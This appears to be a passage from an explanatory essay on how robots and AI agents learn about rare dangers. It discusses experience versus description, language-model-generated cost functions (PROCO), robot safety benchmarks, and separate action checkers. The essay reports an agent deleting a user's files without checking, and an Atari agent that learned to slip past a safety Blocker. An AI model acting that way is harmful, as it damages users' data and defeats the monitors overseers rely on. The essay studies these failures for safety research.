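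One of the six problems offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, but 72% of the students who had pressed the buttons chose it, compared with 36% of those who had read the description. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students chose as if rare events were less likely than they really were when they learned from experience, and more likely when they learned from a description.

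Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times each. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw the rare outcome, a gain of 32. Averaged over the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. Students chose the option with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when that outcome had appeared less often than expected, and 50% of the time otherwise. Hertwig and colleagues considered a second cause, that people give too much weight to their most recent draws.

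Later studies have found similar differences between choices based on description and choices based on experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, describes these differences as systematic.

The students at the buttons were in much the same position as an agent that computes CVaR from a crash-free record, and a mentor can be too. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read this figure on a website, while most doctors have vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. Similarly, a safety driver who has spent a thousand hours in a car without an incident may trust it more than someone who has only read the accident statistics.

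Experience can also override a description of a risk. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

### From a written warning to a cost function

An agent could use written warnings directly if something translated them into losses. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their method, PROCO, is for fixed datasets that contain few accidents or none.

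Human intervention is one reason a dangerous state can look safe in an agent's records. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall and needs 50 cm to stop, and a person catches it 30 cm away. The record ends without a collision, although the robot could no longer have stopped in time on its own. An algorithm that learns only from recorded violations treats that final state like any other.

PROCO prompts the language model with a description of the task and the safety rule to write a program that marks states as unsafe. The program should be stricter than the rule. For example, if the rule forbids only contact with the wall, the program might mark every state within 20 cm of it. The designers then test the program. If they have a few unsafe examples (PROCO allows for at most 100), the program must mark all of them. The share of the safe record that it marks must also fall within a range the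 designers have chosen. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.

PROCO also trains several models of how the robot moves, and uses them to continue the recorded runs with slightly random actions. It keeps the simulated runs that enter an unsafe state. From these it learns a value for each state and action,

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

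where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere, and $s'$ ranges over the next states that the models predict. The formula assumes that the most dangerous prediction is right and that the robot then responds as well as it can. If $Q_h$ is positive for every action, PROCO treats the state as already lost. The stricter program helps here because the simulation has to be accurate only until the robot is 20 cm from the wall, not until it hits it.

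Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with several existing algorithms on simulated robot tasks. They report improvements of over 400% in safety performance when the records contained only safe behaviour.

This turns an unsampled catastrophe into one that the agent can weigh, but somebody has to write the safety rule first, because the language model only translates rules and does not search for missing ones. If the record has no unsafe examples, the only test left is whether the program marks about the right share of states as unsafe, and a program that marks the wrong 5% could pass. Costs are either 0 or 1, so a scratch counts as much as a death unless the designers add their own scale.

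### Collections of known hazards

Written rules don't have to depend on one engineer's memory. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) used language models to write "constitutions" for robots. The models propose a rule against each of many undesirable situations and then summarise the rules. The paper also introduced ASIMOV, a large set of test questions about whether a robot's behaviour would be safe. Automatic amendments improved the ASIMOV scores of both generated and human-written constitutions.

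*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that starts from real hospital injury reports and lists of physical limits that robots must respect. AI models turn these into text, images and videos for testing other models. Each report describes someone else's accident, so an agent that learns from the reports no longer depends on its own experience. The sources are continually updated, so later versions of the benchmark can include new kinds of injury.

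### Knowing a danger and acting on it

A language model may take a dangerous action even when it can identify the danger. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 cases in which AI agents had taken risky actions with simulated software tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

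The experiment tested models on each case in three ways. First, the models read a general description of the situation and the action, and judged whether the action was risky. Next, they answered the same question after reading the full log. Finally, they took the agent's place just before the risky action and continued from there. The models recognised over 98% of the risks from the general description and 60% to 88% from the log, but when put in the agent's place they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

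These figures probably make the gap look larger than it is. All the cases in the first two tests were risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The cases also came from runs that had already gone wrong. An automatic evaluator had flagged 524 of the 934 original runs as risky. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better, although in this group the more capable models did not have a smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

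Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review every proposed action, after another step had restated the situation in general terms. This raised the average share of safe runs across eight models from 14% to 69%, while adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt raised it only to 45%. The models already had the necessary knowledge, but they used it more reliably when judging an action than when trying to finish a task.

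*SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports a similar pattern for household robots. Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 0.7% of hazards from misused appliances when it had to plan and watch for danger at the same time, and 71.1% when a separate judge identified the hazards for it. However, in one setting with extra data about the scene, the judge identified 57.2% of all hazards, but the acting model dealt with only 32.5%.

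Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGuard*, trained a model specifically to check whether a robot's action is safe in a given scene, using 15,100 pairs of a scene and an action. The model needs both because wiping the table can be safe in the same kitchen where pouring water near a socket is dangerous. A model given only the scene would either miss the danger or block both actions.

A checker like this does the job of the person in the Atari experiments without fatigue. However, Tang and colleagues tested their checker with agents that had not trained against it. The Road Runner agent trained against the Blocker and eventually found a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognise.

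### Dangers that nobody has met or imagined

People can sometimes warn of a danger before anyone has suffered from it, when they understand the mechanism behind it. As Saunders and colleagues note, chemists know to avoid certain substances to which no human has ever been exposed. They know this because they understand how similar substances act on the body.

A mentor who doesn't know about a danger can be confidently wrong. A robot nurse that asked the French doctors in Panama for help would have learned to put bowls of water under the bed legs, and its regret compared with its mentors would have been zero even as mosquitoes bred in the bowls. A language model trained on the medical texts of the time would probably have given the same advice.

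New machines can also create hazards that no injury report covers yet, because nobody has used the machines. The first injury adds a report, and other machines can then learn from it. This works for injuries such as a burned hand, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to write the report.
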